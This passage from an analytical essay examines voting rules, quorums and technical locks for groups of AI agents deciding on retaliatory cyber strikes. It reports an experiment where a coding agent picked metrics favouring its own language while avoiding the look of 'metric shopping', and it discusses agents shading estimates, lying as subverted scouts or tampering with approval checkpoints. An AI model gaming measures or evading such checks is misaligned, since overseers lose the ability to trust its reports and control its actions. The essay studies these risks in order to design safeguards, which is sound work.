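C(n, j) a^j (1−a)^(n−j),

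where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The probability a is higher for good projects than for bad ones, since the members have some ability to tell them apart.

A polyarchy is an organisation in which any member can accept a project alone. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level in turn, and in a committee, all the members judge every project and a set number must approve. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer judgements because it stops at the first refusal. If each of nine agents approved 30% of bad strikes, a hierarchy would make an average of 1.4 judgements per bad strike, while a committee would always make nine.

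### When letting anyone decide works better

An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), makes a case for the any-one rule. It compares a polyarchy of two firms, either of which can accept a project, with a hierarchy of two bureaus, both of which must approve it. If each member approves a project with probability a, the polyarchy accepts it with probability a(2−a) and the hierarchy with probability a², so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy whenever the members' approval rates for good and bad projects add up to less than 1.

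This condition means that the members are strict. If each approves 50% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 75% of the good projects and 19% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 25% and 1%, so the polyarchy does better. If the members are lenient and each approves 90% of good projects and 50% of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 99% and 75%, while the hierarchy accepts 81% and 25%, so the hierarchy does better by the same amount.

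Sah and Stiglitz think the conditions favouring polyarchies are more plausible, because unprofitable ideas probably outnumber profitable ones and sensible firms will therefore be strict. In a version of their model where each firm sets its own standard, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good. Its firms then set the standard so high that no bad project passes. Each firm also rejects many good projects, but the polyarchy makes up for this by having two chances to accept each one.

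Nine agents using the best common threshold outperform a single decision-maker for the same reason. But in Sah and Stiglitz's example, a high enough standard excludes every bad project because the errors have an upper limit, which isn't true of an agent that sometimes misreads its logs completely. The assumption of equal stakes also suits new products better than attacks. Suppose each agent approves 70% of good strikes and 30% of bad ones, four in five possible strikes are bad, and a bad strike loses ten times what a good one gains. With two agents, the any-one rule's extra losses from bad strikes would then be forty times its extra gains from good ones.

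### Deriving the best quorum

The best quorum depends on how accurate the agents are, how often escalation is right, and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an agent votes correctly, which is the same whether escalation is right or wrong, and suppose the votes are independent. Let π be the prior probability that escalation is right, g the gain from escalating if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong.

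Suppose that k agents approve and n−k object. Each approval multiplies the odds that the strike is good by p/(1−p), and each objection divides them by the same amount. After the vote the odds are

[π/(1−π)] × [p/(1−p)]^(2k−n).

A strike is worth making if these odds, multiplied by g, are greater than L. Setting the two sides equal, taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k = n/2 + ln[(1−π)L/(πg)] / (2 ln[p/(1−p)]),

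which the company should round up to a whole number of votes. The first term is half the group. The second is the additional margin that the prior odds and the stakes require, and it shrinks as the agents become more accurate. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, had already derived a best special majority from the size of the group, its members' ability and the initial bias towards the status quo.

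Suppose that for the nine agents, p is 0.7, π is 0.2 and L is ten times g. The formula gives 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7, so the best quorum is 7 of 9. The table compares this quorum with others. The last column gives the average result per opportunity if a good strike gains one day of normal service and a bad one loses ten.

| Quorum | Wrongful escalation | Missed escalation | Average result (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
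| 1 of 9 (any-one rule) | 96% | near 0% | −7.48 |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 10% | 10% | −0.61 |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 27% | −0.06 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 54% | +0.06 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.04% | 80% | +0.04 |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | near 0% | 96% | +0.01 |

Only the three strictest rules do better than never letting the agents strike, which would give a result of zero. A majority vote is right nine times out of ten but still loses more than half a day per opportunity, because bad opportunities are four times as common as good ones and a strike on a bad one loses ten times as much time as a strike on a good one gains. The best quorum gains only 0.06 days per opportunity, compared with 0.20 for perfect knowledge. With these numbers, the company has only a weak case for letting its agents strike at all.

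The number of votes needed depends on the stakes and on the agents' accuracy. If a wrongful strike loses a hundred times what a good one gains, the company needs all nine votes, and if it loses a thousand times as much, even a unanimous vote is not enough evidence. At the original stakes, a unanimous vote is also not quite enough if each agent is right only 60% of the time. A company that believed its agents were 70% accurate when they were 60% accurate would require 7 of 9 votes, strike in 2.5% of the cases where it shouldn't, and lose 0.15 days per opportunity on average.

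### Why 99 agents need only 52 votes

The group size, n, affects only the first term of the formula, so the margin above half does not grow with n. With 99 agents of the same accuracy and the same stakes, k is 49.5 + 2.2 = 51.7, so the company needs 52 votes. Both kinds of error then fall below one in a thousand.

Under these assumptions, a vote of 52 to 47 provides the same evidence as a vote of 7 to 2, although it looks much less convincing. In each case approvals outnumber objections by five, which multiplies the odds by about 69 and moves them from 4 to 1 against the strike to about 17 to 1 in favour, above the 10 to 1 that the stakes require. List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* traces this result to a formula of Condorcet's, in which the probability that a majority is right depends on each voter's competence and the difference between the two sides' votes, but not on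 the number of voters or the proportion in favour.

Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 article reaches a matching conclusion. If members are equally likely to make either kind of error, the best quorum rises by half a vote for each added member, and the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. A company that expanded from nine agents to 99 and kept the same proportion would require 77 votes and miss more than nine in ten of the good strikes.

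However, a real vote of 52 to 47 should make the company suspicious. If 99 independent agents are each right 70% of the time, about 69 of them will usually approve a good strike and about 30 a bad one, so a near-even split should almost never happen. When it does, the most likely explanation is that this intrusion has confused the agents or misled many of them in the same way. In that case, the margin of five is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

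The margin does grow with n if the agents lean towards escalation. Sah and Stiglitz allow the two error rates to differ. Suppose each agent approves 80% of good strikes but also 40% of bad ones. An approval doubles the odds that a strike is good, while an objection divides them by three. At the same stakes, nine such agents need 8 votes and 99 need 63. If they approved 90% of good strikes and 60% of bad ones, a majority of a large fleet would approve nearly every strike, good or bad, and 99 agents would need 79 votes. Language models have often chosen to escalate in simulated crises, so an owner should measure how often they approve bad strikes separately from how often they reject good ones.

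### When the votes share an error

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Suppose the agents' errors have a standard deviation of one day and a correlation of 0.8, split into a shared and a private part as before. At V = −1, one agent would strike wrongly 16% of the time. A majority of nine would do so about 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent. A majority of a very large fleet would still do so about 13% of the time.

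Adding agents barely helps because voting cancels only the private errors. In a very large fleet, the middle estimate almost equals V plus the shared error, √0.8 U. It is above zero whenever U exceeds 1.12, which happens 13% of the time however many agents vote.

A stricter quorum still reduces wrongful strikes, but much less than it would if the agents were independent. When errors have a correlation of 0.8, requiring all nine agents to agree lowers the rate of wrongful strikes at V = −1 to about 4%, while independent agents would almost never all approve such a strike. Correlation also lowers the share of strikes that unanimity misses at V = +1, from about 79% when errors are independent to 36% at a correlation of 0.8. The more error the agents share, the less the choice of quorum matters, because the group behaves more like a single agent.

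The quorum formula would mislead an owner badly here, because it counts every vote as new evidence. In the extreme case, nine identical agents always vote alike, so their unanimous approval provides no more evidence than a single vote. In the earlier example, this would raise the chance that a strike is good from 20% to only 37%. The stakes require 91%, so the right rule for that fleet would be never to strike.

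A quorum is much more useful against an error that affects one agent alone. Under the any-one rule, a 1% chance per agent of grossly misreading the logs gave nine agents a 9% chance of starting a disastrous fight. Requiring a second approval cuts this to about 0.3%, if the other agents would correctly reject the strike. Even copies of one model can get this benefit, as long as they do not all misread the same entry.

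Mixing models from different developers is a poor safeguard under the any-one rule but more useful with a quorum, because several agents must then be wrong together to cause a mistake. The gain may be small, since in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families barely reduced their joint mistakes.

### Voting against one's own evidence

So far we have assumed that each agent votes according to its own logs. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that rational jurors may vote against their own evidence when a conviction requires a unanimous vote. As a result, unanimity can produce high rates of both false convictions and false acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury.

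The earlier results for fifteen rational agents under the any-one rule also use their model, and the same reasoning applies in reverse when approval must be unanimous. Suppose all fifteen must approve a strike and everything else is unchanged, so each signal is still right 75% of the time. An agent with an unfavourable signal is decisive only if the other fourteen approve. If they vote honestly, they must all have favourable signals, which together far outweigh its own. It should therefore approve the strike despite its own signal.

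If every agent reasoned this way, they would all approve everything and their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, an agent with an unfavourable signal objects about 15% of the time. The fifteen agents then launch 18% of bad strikes and miss 43% of good ones. Three rational agents would launch only 11% of bad strikes, so the larger group is more dangerous. Fifteen honest agents under the same rule would launch about one in a billion bad strikes, but would miss 99% of good ones. Under majority rule, fifteen honest agents would launch less than 2% of bad strikes and miss less than 2% of good ones.

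People do vote in this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a choice like a jury's, under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of them voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

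For votes taken without discussion, Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single stray vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so these mistakes protect the innocent. Agents that reason more consistently than people do could lose this protection.

Having the agents vote in sequence does not remove the incentive. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione (2000) found the same unintuitive predictions for sequential votes. But *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the model and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity outperforms every other rule. For agents, a mistrial would mean gathering new evidence and voting again when they disagreed,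 instead of treating a single objection as a final decision to hold back.

Choosing the right quorum removes the incentive without any such changes. Suppose there are nine agents of 70% accuracy, the quorum is 7, and the stakes require odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the strike. An agent's vote is decisive only when six of the other eight approve. If its own signal is favourable, seven of the nine signals are favourable and the odds are 17 to 1, so it should approve. If its signal is unfavourable, only six are favourable and the odds are about 3 to 1, so it should object. Each agent therefore does best by voting honestly.

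More generally, *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that honest voting under a quorum is rational only if no other quorum would serve the group better. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) adds that the best quorum is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in a mixture of the two. An owner can therefore choose a quorum without knowing how sophisticated its agents are. The 2007 result fails if voters have different degrees of confidence and can choose how sure they must be before approving. Agents that estimate V as a number are in that position, so their owner should fix both the quorum and the lowest estimate at which they approve.

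### Vetoes

Unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse by giving every agent a veto, so the most pessimistic agent decides for the group. If V is +1 and nine independent agents take their estimates at face value, at least one will object 79% of the time. Under the any-one rule, at least one would launch a strike worth −1 equally often.

The two opposite errors seldom do equal harm. In the nine-agent example with p = 0.7, unanimity gives up almost all the possible gain from striking, while the any-one rule loses about seven and a half days per opportunity. Giving every agent a veto is the safer mistake when most attacks are unwise and retaliation is severe. If four in five possible strikes were good and missing one did ten times as much harm as a wrongful strike, the best quorum would fall to 3 of 9, and giving every agent a veto would be disastrous.

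The voting rule also affects how many agents an intruder must subvert. One is enough to start a fight under the any-one rule or to prevent a counter-attack under unanimity. With a quorum of 7 of 9, the intruder needs three agents to block every strike and seven to launch one without any honest approval. With fewer than seven, it can still make honest agents' mistakes more likely to cause a wrongful strike. One subverted agent that always approves raises the rate of wrongful strikes from 0.4% to 1.1%, and two raise it to 2.9%.

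### A single decider

Naming one agent in advance to decide, as in Bostrom and colleagues' rule that the tallest member decides, removes both the curse and its reverse, because no other agent can start or stop anything. But the group then uses only one agent's evidence. If the nine agents are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the single decider is wrong in 30% of cases, compared with 10% for a majority vote.

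When the agents are copies of one model, letting a single agent decide can be almost as accurate as holding a vote. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, a majority vote among nine agents does barely better than one agent. A vote would still protect the company against large errors that the other agents don't share, which a lone decider would act on every time.

A single agent can outperform a vote if it is clearly the best judge. A majority of nine independent agents that are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time, so an agent that is right 95% of the time should decide alone instead of leaving the decision to an equal vote. The company would have to know which agent this was.

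### Members who want different things

All these rules assume that members want the same outcome and disagree only about how to get it, but members of a coalition may also want different outcomes. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies this problem for geoengineering, the kind of planetary cooling in Bostrom and colleagues' example. One country could afford to cool the planet alone, and other countries would find the cooling difficult to reverse. Each country has its own preferred amount of cooling, so the one that wants the most sets the level for everybody. Weitzman calls this country the dominant "free driver", in contrast to free riders, who leave others to pay for cutting emissions.

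The result resembles the unilateralist's curse but has a different cause. Every country in Weitzman's model knows exactly which level suits it best, so more accurate information would not remove the conflict.

In the model, a citizen loses λ for each unit of cooling above their preferred level and 1−λ for each unit below it. Weitzman thinks too much geoengineering is probably the more dangerous error, which makes λ greater than one half. Suppose a fraction F of citizens already have as much cooling as they want or more. Per unit, a little more cooling harms these citizens by λF in total and benefits the rest by (1−λ)(1−F). The harm and benefit are equal when F is 1−λ, and beyond that point more cooling does more harm than good.

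Weitzman proves that this level is the stable outcome of a voting rule under which an increase requires a share λ of the votes and a decrease requires only a share 1−λ. He proposes a λ of three quarters, so three quarters of the votes could raise the level and one quarter could lower it.

The same rule could decide how many of the intruders' servers a coalition of nine companies should wipe in a counter-attack. Suppose each company has one vote, and their preferred numbers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 20. If any company can act alone, the coalition wipes 20. Under the three-quarters rule, seven of the nine companies (78%) approve going from zero servers to one, which is enough. Only six (67%) approve going from one to two, so the coalition stops at one. Two companies would prefer zero, but a decrease needs a quarter of the votes, or at least three companies.

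Because the outcome is always the preference at a fixed rank, a company gains nothing by exaggerating what it wants. A company that prefers 20 servers could ask for 200 without changing the result.

The easier rule for decreases is also relevant to escalation. A coalition that needed seven votes to start attacking and seven to stop could continue long after most of its members had turned against the fight. If it needed seven votes to continue, any three companies could end the attack.

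Weitzman acknowledges that his theorem needs every citizen in every country to have the same λ, which he calls a very strong assumption, and that he chose three quarters somewhat arbitrarily. He also says his proposal is almost surely naïve, since very few international votes bind the countries that lose them. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), by contrast, treat the two alternatives alike and find that simple majority voting is best if the members' preferences are independent, though other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. The case for a supermajority in Weitzman's model therefore comes from the greater harm of doing too much, not from disagreement itself.

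In a large group, the best quorum depends heavily on whether members disagree about facts or about what they want. When 99 independent agents share the same aims but disagree about facts, the best quorum in the earlier example is 52. If they disagree about what they want, Weitzman's rule requires 75 votes for an increase, because each additional member's interests count as much as anyone else's. An owner who used a quorum of 52 for a coalition with conflicting interests would let a bare majority impose a fight on the rest.

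### Who should have a vote

When the disagreement is about facts, votes should go to agents with good, independent evidence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that the best rule weights each member's vote by its competence. If an agent is equally likely to err in either direction, its weight is proportional to ln[p/(1−p)], where p is the probability that it is right. An agent that is right 95% of the time should have about three and a half times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time, and one that is right half the time should have none.

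Giving every agent an equal vote can make a group less accurate. If two agents that are each right 70% of the time join one that is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. If the first agent is right 80% of the time, adding the same two raises accuracy to 83%. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, one member is always right and the other two are each right two-thirds of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right eight times out of nine. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the group is always right.

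Giving each agent one vote is particularly risky in a coalition, because copies are easy to make. If one company ran a hundred agents and eight others ran one each, the first company's model would decide every vote, including those on which it was badly mistaken. Giving each owner one vote prevents this, although owners that use the same model would still share its errors.

Adding a person's vote may help more than adding many copies of the agent, if the person makes different mistakes. When the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a majority of nine agents launches a strike worth −1 about 14% of the time. If a strike also needs the approval of a duty officer who is as accurate as a single agent but whose errors are independent of the agents', the rate falls to about 2%, which no number of additional copies could achieve. When the strike is worth +1, however, requiring the officer's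 approval raises the rate of missed strikes from 14% to about 27%. The benefit depends on the officer examining the evidence independently, since someone who only reads the agents' summary will probably repeat their mistakes.

People who would bear the consequences also have a claim to vote, even if they know nothing about the intrusion. In Weitzman's scheme, each country's voting weight is proportional to its population, whether or not the country could carry out geoengineering itself. The electricity company's customers can say how bad a week without power would be compared with a week of continued intrusion. Their answers help determine L and g, which the company needs before it can set a quorum for its agents. Asking customers whether a particular strike would succeed would only add noise, because they cannot judge an intruder's servers.

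## Sharing estimates before the decision

In a vote, an agent that expects a strike to lose 2.4 days counts the same as one that expects it to lose 0.2. If the nine agents report their estimates instead, the company can also consider how large a gain or loss each one expects. Suppose five agents expect a gain of 0.3 days and four expect a loss of 3. A majority would approve the strike, even though the average estimate is a loss of about 1.2 days. The split is also a warning, because the four pessimists may have found something that the other five missed.

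### The average of nine estimates

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n, as de Moivre's result implies. For nine agents whose errors have a standard deviation of one day, the average has a standard deviation of a third of a day. If V is −1, the average is above zero only when it is at least three standard deviations too high, which happens 0.1% of the time.

The table compares this rule with the earlier ones for nine independent agents. The last column again assumes a bell-curve prior for V with mean 0 and variance 1, under which perfect knowledge would gain 0.40 days per opportunity.

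| Rule | Wrongful escalation at V = −1 | Missed escalation at V = +1 | Average gain (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent may strike | 79% | near 0% | 0.15 |
| One named agent decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Any agent may strike, using the best common threshold | 6% | 3% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.37 |
| Strike if the average estimate is above zero | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.38 |

Averaging the estimates gains only slightly more than a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues compared similar rules for five agents and also found that majority voting came close to the best possible payoff. A majority vote follows the median estimate, which for nine agents has a standard deviation of 0.41 days, about the same as the average of six estimates. Most of the improvement over the any-one rule comes from no longer letting the highest estimate decide.

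Pooled estimates also need a smaller safety margin. Suppose the company knows from experience that possible strikes are worth −1 on average, with the same spread as before. A lone agent should strike only if its estimate is above +1, but the average of nine estimates only needs to be above +0.11, because it is much stronger evidence.

Averaging does not remove shared error. If the agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is ρ + (1−ρ)/n, which never falls below ρ. When V is −1 and the correlation is 0.8, the average of nine estimates is above zero about 14% of the time, which is no real improvement on a majority vote.

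### Extreme and false reports

The average is much easier to distort than the median. In the original case, the nine estimates had an average of −1 and a median of −1.1. Suppose the ninth agent misreads its logs and reports +12 instead of +0.8. The average rises to +0.24 and the company strikes, but the median stays at −1.1.

An intruder who controlled the ninth agent could make the average positive with any report above +9.8. The intruder would need false reports from four more agents to make the median positive. Even if the most pessimistic agent claimed a gain of a thousand days, the median would rise only to −0.8.

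If each agent has a 1% chance of a wild misreading, averaging carries the same 9% risk of disaster as the any-one rule, because one estimate can outweigh the other eight. With the median, five agents would have to misread the situation at once. The company could also limit every report to between −5 and +5 days, so the ninth agent could raise the average no higher than −0.53. When opponents may tamper with the agents, the median's resistance to false reports matters more than the small loss of accuracy.

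### Should rational agents agree?

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who start with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In Aumann's example, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each see one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to exchange revised numbers several times before they agree.

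Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people have identical priors, or that they can easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. Copies of one model come closer to having identical priors, since they had the same training. But the theorem also requires agents to revise their beliefs correctly, and Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when only the order of the options changed.

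The condition of common knowledge is harder to meet, because copies can misjudge what other copies think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the same scenario, such as a suspicious bank transfer, and recorded whether each would proceed, block it or send it for review. Each copy then read ambiguous comments, supposedly from its peers, that hinted at a wrong answer, and guessed what most of the others had privately decided. The guesses were wrong 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 67% for random guesses among the three options.

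The nine agents could solve this by exchanging their actual estimates, but only if they trust one another's reports, as Aumann's theorem requires. A subverted agent would break that condition. The theorem also guarantees only that the agents will agree, so copies that share an error can agree on a wrong answer.

Agents can agree on an estimate without having learned what the others know. Suppose a strike is worthwhile only if exactly one of two servers is still running, and each is independently running with a probability of one half. One agent can see only the first server, and another can see only the second. Whatever they see, both estimate a 50% chance that the strike is worthwhile. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they would know whether the strike is worthwhile if they told each other what they saw.

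Agents should therefore report their evidence, or at least how much they have. In the earlier example, eight accurate agents have a standard deviation of half a day each, and one noisy agent has a standard deviation of two days. A plain average of their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.27 days. Weighting each estimate by one divided by its variance, which gives each accurate agent sixteen times the weight of the noisy one, reduces this to 0.18 days.

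### Facts that only one agent knows

Sharing estimates can fail badly when the agents have some evidence in common. Suppose all nine agents know that the intruders' servers are poorly defended, which makes a strike look two days better. Each agent also knows of a different danger that makes the strike look half a day worse. Every agent estimates a gain of 1.5 days, because it counts the whole advantage but only one of the nine dangers, and the average is also 1.5 days. All nine dangers together come to 4.5 days, so the strike would actually lose 2.5 days.

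Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts that everybody knows point to the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. Discussion often fails to bring the scattered facts together. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups spent more of their discussion on facts they all knew than on facts only some of them knew, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members had all the facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that people have limited time and effort for sharing facts, and tend to offer the ones that support the option they already prefer.

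Anthropic tested groups of four AI agents on tasks of this kind, such as choosing whom to hire or which property to buy. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option.

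A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Discussions failed because agents didn't share decisive facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree. An electricity company could reduce this problem by having each agent add its findings to a common file before any agent argues for a decision. Adding more copies that read the same logs would not help. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) makes the related point that asking one agent repeatedly cannot bring scattered clues together.

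Full sharing is not always possible. Bostrom and colleagues point out that communication takes time, that agents may not know who else could act, and that sharing the information may be dangerous. An intruder who can read the common file would learn what the company knows and that it is considering a strike. Even fully briefed people often still disagree, so the group also needs a rule for deciding.

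### The influence of earlier answers

Agents that hear each other's opinions before forming their own can lose much of the benefit of being a group. Suppose the nine agents announce in turn whether they favour a strike, and each has evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position, so none of their announcements reveals anything new. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third. The group reaches the wrong answer about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for a secret majority vote. With 99 agents, a secret vote would almost never be wrong, but announcing in turn would still fail about 16% of the time.

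Language models can also follow a majority when they should not. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five peers, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two misleading peers but collapsed with three. With all five arguing for the wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. A single misleading peer usually reduced accuracy more when it wrote three paragraphs than when it wrote one sentence.

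Most of these models were small and are now old, although a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable. Deferring to three peers that agree would be sensible if their errors were independent, but copies of one model share many errors.

An agent can follow a majority that does not exist. In the experiment by Sheshanarayana and colleagues, the ambiguous comments lowered the accuracy of all nine models. The smallest drop was about 13 percentage points and the largest was 48, for Qwen-2.5-7B, which fell from 77% to 29%. In 47% of scenarios, at least three of the four copies of that model were right on their own, but no more than one was still right after reading the comments. The researchers wrote the comments to point towards a wrong answer, so these figures measure how easily the copies could be misled, not how often ordinary discussion misleads them.

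Each agent should therefore record its estimate before it sees anyone else's. This keeps the agents' errors independent, which averaging requires, and lets the company check later whether the group changed its mind because of new facts or pressure. When Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed the copies one another's recorded private decisions, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B returned to 77%. Most other models also recovered, but Llama-3.1-8B became slightly less accurate than after the comments alone.

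In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit in ordinary debates between agents. By default, the agents often just polished the first agent's answer. Making every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy on one reasoning test by an average of 3.3 points. Letting them see one another's previous solutions without discussing them raised it by 7.4 points. More rounds of discussion before the vote tended to make the answers slightly worse.

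In the Delphi technique, which Aumann mentions as a practical way to reconcile probabilities, participants give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates in private. The nine agents could do the same and take the median of their second estimates. One revision lets each agent use the others' facts without a long debate that the most insistent agent could win.

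### Misleading reports

Agents that share information also have to decide whom to believe. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

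Suspicion helps agents in this experiment, but in the hidden-profile tasks they do better when they believe one agent that contradicts the rest. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one failure and worsen the other. Human institutions make trust depend on the circumstances. A court, for example, gives less weight to testimony from someone with a stake in the result but can still accept the word of a lone witness. The electricity company could similarly ask a second agent to check any log entry that would change the decision.

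Overlapping logs would make such checks easier. If at least three agents can see each part of the network, a false report from one of them will contradict at least two others. But the overlap also makes the agents' estimates less independent, which reduces the benefit of averaging them.

An agent can also mislead by shading its estimate to influence the result, without stating anything false. Suppose the ninth agent expects a gain of 0.8 days and thinks the others are mistaken. If the company uses the average, the agent can bring it up to +0.8 by reporting +17. If the others expect this, they may exaggerate in the opposite direction, and the reports soon carry very little information. If the company uses the median instead, the ninth agent gains nothing by exaggerating, as under Weitzman's voting rule.

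Using the median does not prevent an agent from influencing what the group measures. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same software in different languages, some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a performance contest. In one case, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. An agent eager to strike could similarly propose measuring V over the next day only, before most of the retaliation arrives. To prevent this, the owner should define V before any dispute begins.

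### Voting, consensus and merged opinions

After sharing what they know, agents can either vote or keep talking until enough of them accept one answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four kinds of voting with three kinds of consensus, using groups of three agents built on Llama 3 models. With the smaller model, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tests, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests.

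Voting did not have a consistently large advantage over consensus on the three reasoning tests. It led by only 0.2 points on one and by 26.4 on another, a set of murder mysteries on which the small model had trouble following instructions under consensus. A larger model did not have this trouble, and the large advantage disappeared. Consensus did better than voting on questions that had no answer in the accompanying text, especially when agreement had to be unanimous. This favours consensus for a group that should usually decline to strike, although recognising an unanswerable question is very different from judging an attack.

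Approval voting, which let agents support as many answers as they liked, failed to produce a decision 59% of the time because agents often approved every answer. A company using a quorum should therefore make each agent choose between striking and holding back, since an agent that finds both acceptable will approve almost any strike.

A third possibility is for one agent, the judge, to read the others' opinions and decide. In an earlier thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) found that judging and voting both did better than consensus on logic problems. But a judge may weigh opinions unequally, and its owner may not know how it weighs them.

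*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) measured this in eight models. Three specialist agents considered a request, such as one from a supervisor in an aviation or emergency service, and a final agent merged their views into a decision to comply, refuse or "escalate". In this software sense, escalating means referring the request to a higher authority, which is usually the cautious choice.

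Averaged over the eight models, an agent working alone referred 3.8% of the requests it should have handled itself. With three specialists and a merging agent, the figure was 28.3%. When only one specialist wanted to refer a request, Mistral-Small-24B referred it 70% of the time, and about 72% of those referrals were unnecessary. Replacing the merging agent with a majority vote cut this model's rate of unnecessary referrals from 46% to 15%, though the 15% excludes cases with no majority. All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so a more balanced panel might produce fewer referrals.

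Not all the models favoured caution. Llama-3.2-3B never followed a lone recommendation to refer, but it followed a lone recommendation to comply 81% of the time, even though the other two specialists disagreed. A merging agent that treated proposals to strike this way would bring the electricity company close to the any-one rule again without the company knowing it. A merging agent that behaved like Mistral-Small-24B would give each of the nine agents something close to a veto.

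An ordinary program that calculates the median avoids this problem, because its owner knows exactly how it combines the estimates. But taking the median would override a lone agent that was right, such as one that had discovered that an intruder's server was running a hospital's equipment. The company should therefore send any such finding to all nine agents and ask each for a new private estimate before the program calculates the median. The finding can then change the decision if the other agents confirm it, while a lone opinion without new facts still counts as one of nine estimates.

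## Making a quorum binding, and what it costs

A quorum works only if no agent can act without it. Suppose the electricity company adopts a quorum of 7 of 9 but leaves every agent able to strike alone. If one agent ignores the result and strikes whenever it is in favour, the rate of wrongful strikes in the earlier example rises from 0.4% to 30%, which is that agent's own error rate. The owner of a fleet can prevent this with technical locks, but a coalition has no common owner to install them.

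### Locks for a fleet

The company can start by taking the tools for breaking into other people's servers away from eight of its nine agents, while leaving them the tools for detecting and repairing damage. If the attack tools sit on a separate machine that runs them only after enough approvals, no agent needs to hold them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. A harness can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. A checkpoint is much stronger than a written instruction not to strike, which the model may misread. But an agent skilled enough to break into an intruder's servers may also be able to tamper with a checkpoint on its own machine. The approval check should therefore be somewhere the agents cannot change,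 such as the gateway that carries the company's outgoing traffic.

Cryptography can enforce the required number of approvals. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it. For a quorum of two, the company draws a line on a graph, uses the height where it crosses the vertical axis as the key, and gives each agent a different point on the line. Any two agents can combine their points to find the line, and so the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. For a quorum of seven, the company uses a curve that takes seven points to determine.

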